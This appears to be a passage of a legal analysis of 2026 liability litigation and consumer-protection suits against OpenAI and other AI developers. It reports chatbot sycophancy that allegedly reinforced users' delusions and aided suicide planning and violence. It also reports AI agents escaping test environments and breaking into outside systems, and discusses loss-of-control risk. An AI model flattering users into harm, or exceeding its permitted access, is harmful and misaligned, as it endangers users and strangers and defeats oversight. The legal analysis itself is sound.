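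Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act can prevent some harm, but companies that break it pay their fines to the authorities, and people injured by AI must seek compensation under another law.

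## What have the injury lawsuits against chatbot makers decided so far?

Nobody has tested the EU's new directive in court. In the United States, people have been suing chatbot makers over deaths and injuries since 2024, but courts have decided very little. By early December 2026, no jury appears to have reached a verdict in these cases, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is defective. The most far-reaching ruling is the *Garcia* order against Character Technologies, in which the court assumed that the mother's allegations were true.

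### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

The largest group of lawsuits is the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, joined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from four California counties. One judge now manages the evidence and the shared legal questions, although each case can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported this, and two plaintiffs opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy decided only that the cases were complex and had enough in common to be handled together. He also paused further challenges to the complaints until another judge took over.

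By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's challenges.

The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the original cases when they asked for coordination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that this description is partisan. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and harm in or after April 2025. Five are about suicides, including those of two boys aged 16 and 17. The other three were brought by adults who say ChatGPT made them delusional.

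All eight plaintiffs allege strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. Four also say that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging suicide. They object to five features in particular:

- sycophancy
- a memory that stores intimate details
- a human-like manner that suggests empathy
- replies that keep the conversation going
- round-the-clock availability

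They also complain that ChatGPT handles crises badly. Sycophancy and crisis handling look like the most promising targets, because OpenAI can measure and improve both without making ChatGPT less useful to most people. Round-the-clock availability is a weak target because nearly all software has it.

The best-known case is about Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025. The court has not resolved whether OpenAI owed him a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. His parents allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology against requests for copyrighted material but not against conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing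 his death. It said that he had broken its terms and evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Newer cases may need different evidence, because proof that GPT-4o was defective in 2025 would not establish that a later model was. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, a year after Adam. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and agreed to schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

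### Lyons and the suits over shootings

Some plaintiffs say a chatbot led its user to hurt someone else. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates say ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court (Fortune, 2025), and that case is now part of the San Francisco group. His estate's case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, is in federal court.

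OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, lists this on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread. Seeborg decided only that the two cases could run at the same time. His reasons still matter for later arguments, because he wrote that a design that encourages suicide does not necessarily encourage violence against others, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other.

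The shooting cases depend even more on what OpenAI knew. Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the gunman on guns, ammunition, and the place and time that would put the most people at risk, according to Fortune (2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists her claims, which include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

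That argument is harder to make about the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims' families say that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). The families filed seven suits in April, and people who were at the school filed thirty more in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

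### How can a plaintiff prove that a trained model has a design defect?

California has two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff can win under either. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The plaintiff doesn't need to propose a better design. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car's wheel assembly that collapsed in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the test to matters that people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors probably don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't help a teenager plan his death. OpenAI has a better argument for requiring expert evidence if the complaint is that flattery worsened a delusion over several weeks. Florida relies more heavily on consumer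 expectations. Its Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that plaintiffs don't have to prove a safer alternative, which could help the Florida State families.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. It considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost and what users would have lost with it. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, an unusual rule that favors plaintiffs.

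National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit this kind of analysis, because no programmer writes the harmful sentence. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words. But tests can measure how often a model endorses a delusion even if nobody can explain why, just as a clinical trial can establish that a drug damages the liver before anyone understands how. In California, the lack of an explanation may hurt the provider, because the provider has to justify the design.

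The plaintiffs could propose at least three safer designs.

Plaintiffs could compare a chatbot with an earlier version of it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI could hardly call the previous version infeasible, because it had just been using it. But this comparison helps only people harmed while the update was running. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, so his parents would need another comparison, such as the model ChatGPT used before GPT-4o.

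Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that kept sycophancy in check. The choice of reward is a human design decision, even though nobody chooses the chatbot's individual sentences. An expert could test the effect of a different reward by training two copies of a model with different rewards and giving both the same test conversations. The provider would reply that users preferred the flattering version, but that is a poor excuse if the flattery also made the product dangerous.

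A safer design could use a separate filter to end a conversation or send the user to a crisis line. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's filter flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI already had the detection technology and only needed to act on its results.

However, cutting off conversations has drawbacks. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If a filter caught 90% of them and wrongly stopped 1% of everyone else, it would interrupt about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. Some of the people it caught might also have been better off talking. A filter that acted only on repeated, high-confidence warnings would make far fewer mistakes and, by his parents' account, would still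 have stopped Adam's conversations.

### How do the plaintiffs argue causation?

Under California law, the defect or negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not necessarily the only one. The Florida State complaint uses the same phrase, according to CyberScoop.

In a suicide case, OpenAI can cite *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeals court held that a person who negligently causes someone's mental distress is not liable for a suicide if the victim still understood the act and could control it. The families can answer that ChatGPT's replies took away that control, and that *Tate* does not apply to a product that allegedly discussed suicide methods with the victim, especially when its maker built filters because it expected such conversations.

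Replaying the conversations could give better evidence. An expert could feed a user's messages into the model she used and into a safer one, a hundred times each because the answers vary. If the original endorsed her delusion in 80 replays and the safer model in 10, the design would account for (80 − 10) / 80, or about 88%, of the endorsements. In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, courts often ask whether a product at least doubled the risk, since the product is then more likely than not to have caused a given injury.

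A model's endorsement of what a user says doesn't show that the model made the user ill, and the user would have written different messages to a different model. Nobody has published figures on how many people become ill while using each version. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but a court can't tell from that estimate how many of them would have been ill anyway. A provider may also have retired the model, so plaintiffs need to ask early for an order to preserve it.

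### OpenAI's possible defenses

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review. If Schulman agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims will probably fail, but the negligence claims can continue.

The defense that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers matters more, because it could defeat negligence claims as well. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs. Osbourne, however, recorded the same songs for everyone and was not answering a particular listener who had just told him that he was suicidal.

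The closest precedent for the shooting cases is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI will not concede this, and much of what ChatGPT allegedly told the Florida gunman may be ordinary information about guns and a campus. A claim that OpenAI should have noticed a dangerous conversation and stopped it is therefore easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a claim that each answer was unlawful.

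Section 230 is a weak defense to these claims. This federal law protects websites from liability for information that comes from "another information content provider", such as a lie that a user posts on Facebook. It does not protect a company that helps create the content, and a chatbot provider's own model composes the answers. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot merely quotes a web page.

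One defense is that the user misused the product, since OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. In California, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable, and a company that trains its chatbot to recommend crisis lines has clearly foreseen conversations about self-harm. The defense is stronger if the user deliberately evaded safeguards, because a jury may then put part of the blame on the user, which would reduce the damages.

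OpenAI can argue that it isn't liable for a crime someone else committed, because people generally have no duty to control a stranger's behavior. The main California exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires therapists to take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI is not a therapist, and it would have to find real threats among millions of novels, jokes and angry remarks. The Tumbler Ridge families have the best answer to this defense, because they allege that OpenAI had already found the threat. The defense is also weaker against a design defect claim, because if the chatbot strengthened Soelberg's belief that his mother wanted to kill him, OpenAI did more than fail to control him.

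### Why these plaintiffs leave out warranty

None of the eight cases in the coordination papers includes a warranty claim, though plaintiffs can bring one alongside other claims. The same papers cite breast implant lawsuits in which most complaints combined strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty.

A warranty claim would add little to these plaintiffs' cases, or to Scott Winters's, and would lead to a dispute over OpenAI's disclaimers. Suzanne Adams's estate and the shooting victims would also have to rely on someone else's contract.

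Warranty is also a poor backup if the strict liability claim fails. A judge who rules that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, will probably also find that it is not a good under Article 2. A negligence claim survives that ruling, which is why nearly every plaintiff pleads negligence alongside strict liability.

### What the Meta and YouTube verdict adds

In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claims. A jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. OpenAI could therefore win its argument that ChatGPT is a service and still lose at trial.

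The verdict also makes causation look less difficult to prove. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, even though many things affect a teenager's mental health.

OpenAI can distinguish the case on free speech grounds because sycophancy, unlike endless scrolling, consists of words. The comparison favors the chatbot plaintiffs on Section 230. Neither Kuhl's ruling nor the verdict binds Schulman. The trial was only the first test case among thousands, and lawyers have since argued about whether to combine the next two (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*).

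### The subscriber's delusion

Jacob Irwin, one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco, has a case much like the subscriber's. Irwin, who was 30, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief in a theory of faster-than-light travel until he needed psychiatric treatment in a hospital. No ruling in his case yet shows whether the subscriber would win.

In California, she should plead both strict liability and negligence and focus on sycophancy. She could point to a less flattering version of the chatbot or a different training reward as a safer design. If she also proved that the design had caused her illness, the provider would have to justify the design. She avoids two of the defenses, because the rule about suicide doesn't apply to her and nobody else committed a crime.

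Causation would probably decide the case, as it would a warranty claim. She has a good claim if she had no earlier symptoms and her chats show the belief growing as the chatbot praised it. If she used ChatGPT and had not opted out of arbitration, OpenAI could try to keep the case from a jury.

She might never get a ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) points out that a company with a winning legal argument can still face costly disclosure of its internal tests and pressure to settle long before trial. A settlement like the one in *Garcia* could pay for her hospital treatment, but the next user's lawyer would face the same unanswered questions.

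## How far can consumer protection statutes reach into how AI is built?

Legislators wrote consumer protection statutes mainly to address false advertising and dishonest selling, but plaintiffs have also used them to challenge how AI is developed. People who sue over injuries have to prove what harmed them, and most also argue that a chatbot is a product. State officials who sue under consumer protection statutes can often avoid both steps. In 2026 nine states sued OpenAI under such statutes, and Florida went on to ask a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside safeguards. Four nonprofits then used California's statute against five AI companies, arguing that the companies cannot control what they are building.

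### What counts as deceptive or unfair?

Many state statutes follow section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC enforces section 5. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

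The test for unfairness, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, has three parts:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. In *International Harvester* (1984), a company's tractors could spray hot fuel when farmers opened the tank, and some farmers were severely burned. The FTC found that the company's silence was not deceptive but its failure to warn adequately was unfair.

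The ban on unfair practices reaches further into how a product is built than the ban on deceptive ones. A company can end a deception by changing its advertisements, without changing its model. A warning is enough to fix an unfair practice only if it lets people avoid the injury. The warning may not help a user who has become delusional, and it does not help a stranger who never sees it.

Florida's courts use nearly the same two tests, according to Florida's complaint against OpenAI. The state's statute covers trade in any "good or service", tangible or intangible, so a court need not decide which of the two ChatGPT is. In three suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, but that argument does not rebut a claim of deception. The state also needs no contract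 with OpenAI, and it can act for people with free accounts, who in Florida's view exchange their data for access.

As in the *Gerber* case about fruit snacks, accurate fine print does not excuse a misleading impression under section 5. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed what looked like small refund checks, and a federal appeals court held this deceptive even though the back of each check explained that cashing it meant signing up for internet service. The notice under ChatGPT's text box is a better defense than an "as is" clause behind a link, because users see it as they type. But users would hardly gather from "can make mistakes" that a chatbot might encourage someone to harm himself.

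### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida therefore pleads strict product liability but not breach of warranty.

In the deception count, Florida challenges what OpenAI told the public. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and did not mention that it can be wrong. OpenAI also said that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The safety claim is the best target because it is specific and a court can test it against what the chatbot told teenagers. The remark about experts sounds more like ordinary boasting. Florida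 also cites a study by the BBC and other broadcasters as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. The study found problems in about 45% of answers, but it covered several chatbots and only questions about the news.

Florida's unfairness counts extend to how ChatGPT was designed. The state alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety testing or age checks, and that features such as its humanlike manner encourage compulsive use. It also alleges that OpenAI collects personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, in violation of a federal privacy law.

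That reference to federal law led to a dispute over which court should hear the case. The defendants moved it to federal court, before Judge Aileen Cannon. Florida replied that it was enforcing only state law and that many of its allegations had nothing to do with children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court returned the case in September because it lacked jurisdiction. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had broken the law.

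Florida wants damages, permanent orders against the practices and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. "Willful" is a low bar, because it includes conduct that the company should have known was unfair or deceptive. The size of the penalty depends mostly on how a court counts violations. If each of 100 misleading advertisements were one violation, the maximum would be $1 million. If OpenAI had unlawfully collected data from 20,000 children and each child counted separately, the maximum would be $200 million. According to Florida's complaint, the state has tens of thousands of users under 13.

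The Act does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, or for damage to property other than what the consumer bought. This exclusion could weaken Florida's case, though the state can answer that it is enforcing the law for the public, not suing over any one person's injury. The exclusion may also explain why Florida added negligence, product liability and nuisance claims.

### The motion against new models

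On September 28, 2026, Florida asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), the state wants the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT
- stop the company from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
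- restrict its human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and its efforts to prolong conversations
- require parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13

Florida bases its request about new models on incidents in which AI agents got around their restrictions and entered other organizations' systems. It connects these incidents to the lawsuit through public nuisance law, which lets a state act against dangers to the community. In the motion, Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

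Florida's best argument relies on public statements by OpenAI and a member of its board. The motion quotes Paul Christiano, who said on joining the board that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It also cites an OpenAI essay that supports enforced slowdowns if they become necessary. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state writes. After these public warnings, OpenAI can hardly claim in court that the danger is imaginary.

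But this argument is in some tension with the deception count. Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding how dangerous its technology is, yet relies on the company's public warnings about that danger. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI warned policymakers about future models while assuring parents that the current one was safe. A judge would have to distinguish between these audiences and models.

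OpenAI's best reply is that the order would be broader than the violation justifies. If its advertisements are misleading, a court can order it to correct them, and if ChatGPT is unsafe for children, a court can require age checks. Neither problem requires a ban on developing a model that no consumer in Florida has used. The company has said it wants rules "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). It had already announced a pause in training its most capable models, so it can argue that the request is not urgent. Florida can answer that the pause is voluntary and OpenAI could end it at any time.

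An order can also be too vague to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", because the company could not tell what it had to do. An order requiring "third-party approved safety guardrails" raises the same problem unless it names the third party and the tests. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on Florida's motion.

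### The suits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI violated state consumer protection laws, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). Such laws generally allow injunctions and civil penalties. News reports on the suits mention no warranty or product liability claims.

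The states mainly complain that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states object to ChatGPT's simulated compassion. The states thus come close to claiming that sycophancy is an unfair practice. They also complain about agents that hack, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

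Sycophancy fits the unfairness test fairly well. Harm that requires hospital treatment is a substantial injury, and a user cannot easily avoid flattery that she mistakes for honest agreement. OpenAI would argue under the third part of the test that a friendly chatbot benefits hundreds of millions of people. But a court should weigh the benefits of the practice, not of the whole product, and flattery adds little benefit if a less flattering version would be almost as useful.

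OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", and it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures may help it oppose an injunction, because courts use injunctions to prevent future harm, but they would not cancel penalties for past conduct.

Free speech will probably be a stronger defense to the states' claims over what ChatGPT told its users than to their claims over what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has already raised the First Amendment against a woman whose husband died in the Florida State shooting.

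Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 under similar laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the same legal strategy has since won $942 million from Meta. The OpenAI suits are at an early stage, and none appears to have produced a ruling.

### What has the FTC done?

The FTC has investigated chatbot makers but does not appear to have sued OpenAI. In July 2023 the press reported that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI to find out, among other things, whether ChatGPT's false statements about real people broke section 5. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The 2025 orders are part of a study,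 which the FTC can conduct without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The study imposes no remedy, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases.

The FTC also has weaker monetary remedies than the states. It usually can't obtain a penalty for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds for consumers.

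The FTC's settlements with other companies show what it can obtain under the two tests, deception and unfairness. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate on general text. In 2025 the company agreed to stop making accuracy claims without evidence, but it could keep selling the same tool. The settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, restricted the technology itself. Its facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the FTC called its failure to prevent such errors unfair. In 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for five years and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

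In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, also agreed to destroy models after the FTC accused it of collecting children's data for them without parental consent. Florida makes a similar accusation against OpenAI, and says that ChatGPT's default settings let the company use conversations for training. Florida does not ask for any model to be deleted, but its children's privacy count could in principle reach further into how OpenAI builds its models than its advertising claims could. All three FTC cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the agency could have imposed these terms without the company's agreement.

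### The suit against loss of control

On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco Superior Court to stop the development of advanced AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. The plaintiffs seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law and bring no warranty or product liability claim.

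Florida complains mostly about what a chatbot does to its users, while the nonprofits object to how the companies develop AI. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits argue that the companies keep making their systems more capable although they do not fully understand them and have "no reliable method to control" them. As evidence, the nonprofits cite agents that escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, as well as the companies' own forecasts. Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

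California's statute bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Fraud is a poor fit because the nonprofits themselves say the companies "have been frank" about the dangers.

The statute's ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff borrow almost any other law and treat a violation of it as unfair competition. Laws against computer intrusion are an obvious choice, and the nonprofits say that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". But California's computer crime statute generally punishes people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, and a company that did not notice its agents had escaped did not knowingly enter one. After many such incidents, the company knows that another is likely. Its conduct then looks reckless, but that still may not satisfy the computer crime statute.

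Public nuisance fits loss of control better. In California it means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to safe surroundings. It is also a misdemeanor, so a company that creates a nuisance acts unlawfully. On this theory, a developer creates a nuisance when it builds a powerful system it knows it can't control, because the public bears a danger that nobody can avoid by declining to use the product. Plaintiffs would not have to prove that the company wanted to harm anyone.

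Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to lawful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The AI companies' warnings could similarly be used to prove what they knew. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. It held that nuisance law does not cover such products and left the policy to legislators.

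The nonprofits could also argue that the practice is unfair, which wouldn't require showing that it violates another law. California courts have used several tests for unfairness in consumer cases, and one resembles the test under section 5. The nonprofits could easily argue that the risk of a catastrophe is substantial and that consumers can't reasonably avoid it. Comparing that risk with the benefits of AI, such as possible medical discoveries, would be harder.

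### Can the nonprofits sue, and can a court order a halt?

The companies will probably first challenge the nonprofits' standing to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a doctors' group could meet this test with the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit. Public Citizen also works on medicine prices and campaign finance, so it can argue that work on AI took staff away from other projects. An organization founded to campaign about AI has a harder time, because it would have spent its money on AI anyway. The case can continue if any one of the four nonprofits has standing.

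A halt to research would be an extraordinary order, but courts have stopped dangerous activities before a disaster occurred. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste because serious harm was highly probable, even though the site had a permit and no explosion had happened. The nonprofits can also argue that money could not repair a catastrophe. They cite a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one.

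The companies can answer that a 25% chance is not "highly probable", and that Amodei's figure is a personal guess about the whole future of AI, not a measurement of what Anthropic's next model will do. Courts are reluctant to act on speculative disasters. In 2008, two men sued the US government over fears that a particle collider in Europe would create a black hole, and a federal appeals court found that a speculative fear gave them no standing. The companies can also argue that an injunction would not prevent the harm, because laboratories in other countries could continue.

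The suit's main weakness is that the harm that would justify a halt is uncertain, while the break-ins that have already happened justify a lesser remedy, such as better isolation of test systems. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court blocked an open-field experiment with genetically modified bacteria until the government had properly studied the risks, but refused to uphold a broader ban on approving other such experiments. A judge who accepted the nonprofits' evidence could likewise require containment and outside testing before a company trains a more capable model. However, the *Heckler* order enforced a federal law that required an environmental study, and the Unfair Competition Law contains no such requirement for AI.

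Free speech is a weaker objection to the nonprofits' suit than to the injury suits. Courts have recognized computer code as speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Training a model in a data center is less like speech than publishing that program was. The objection would become serious if an order also stopped researchers from publishing their findings.

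The objection that elected legislators should decide is harder to overcome. California courts can decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law case that would make them set complex economic policy. The companies can point out that a 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to obtain approval for new models. One judge would be choosing a stricter policy for an industry with customers worldwide, after hearing only the parties' evidence.

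The nonprofits' best answer is that legislators wrote the Unfair Competition Law broadly because they could not foresee every harmful practice. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. By that reasoning, a law that requires companies to report dangerous incidents does not authorize them to cause any. This answer should allow a narrow claim about containment to proceed, but it seems unlikely to persuade a judge to halt AI development at five companies. No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet.

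### The stranger's computer system

The rules on deception do little for the stranger whose system the chatbot damaged, because he never relied on anything the provider said. The rules on unfairness help him much more. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a company ran a website that let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Criminals used it to take money from the accounts of people who had never dealt with the company. A federal appeals court held that the practice was unfair, even though others committed the fraud, because the company's own system produced the checks.

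An AI agent that breaks into a computer during an ordinary errand is a similar case, and in one way clearer, because no criminal shares the blame. The damage may be substantial, particularly if the same fault affects many people, and a stranger whose computer was broken into could not have avoided it by reading a warning. The provider could not justify leaving out an easy-to-add safeguard, such as making the agent ask before it enters an unfamiliar system, by arguing that useful agents benefit millions of customers.

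He might win under these statutes and still not recover the cost of his repairs. Penalties in a state's suit go to the state, and Florida's Act excludes private claims for damage to property that was not part of a purchase. In California, his standing is better than the nonprofits' because he has lost money and property, but a private plaintiff can obtain only an injunction and the return of money or property that the defendant took from him. The provider took nothing from him, so he could only ask a judge to order safer agents for everyone. He would have to sue for negligence or product liability to recover the cost of his computer.

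## Would these laws give providers a reason to align their models?

Lawsuits compensate people for past losses, but the prospect of being sued can also change how a company builds its next product. If wrong answers and damaged computers cost a provider money, it has a reason to improve its model's alignment, which is the degree to which the model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, honestly and without harming others. Economists have studied such incentives since the 1970s, mostly with appliances and cars in mind.

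### Why would a company offer a warranty?

*Guarantees and Risk-Sharing* (Heal, 1977) treats a warranty as insurance. A broken product can be a serious loss for one buyer, but a company with many customers can predict roughly how many claims it will face and add the cost to the price. Both sides can gain if the company carries the risk. This arrangement suits washing machines better than chatbots, because a wrong answer may do far more harm to one subscriber than to another who pays the same price.

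A warranty can also be evidence of quality, as Spence (1977) and Grossman (1981) showed. Suppose a provider paid users 50 cents for every proven wrong answer. By the earlier estimate, a person who asks 1,000 everyday questions a month would get five or six wrong answers from a model that rarely guesses and about 34 from one that often does. The promise would cost the first model's provider about $3 a month per subscriber and the second's about $17, out of a $20 fee. Only the first could easily afford it, so buyers could take the promise as evidence that a model rarely guesses. In Grossman's model, buyers also assume that a company without a warranty is hiding poor quality, so every company except the worst offers one.

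Chatbot providers offer no such guarantee. One reason may be that a guarantee works only if someone can cheaply decide whether an answer was wrong. Users could also hunt for trick questions to collect the 50 cents. And buyers in Grossman's model notice what a contract leaves out, while real buyers rarely read the contract.

Priest (1981), in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, compared written warranties on dozens of household products and found that signaling explained them poorly. He argued that a warranty assigns each precaution to whoever can take it more cheaply. For example, the manufacturer makes a washing machine durable, and the owner avoids overloading it. Cooper and Ross (1985) modeled a similar idea mathematically. In their model, full coverage makes buyers careless and no coverage makes the manufacturer careless, so the best warranty often covers only part of the loss.

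A chatbot provider can train its model to guess less, and a user can check an important answer. But as people hand more work to agents, they can realistically check less of it.

### Why make the maker pay?

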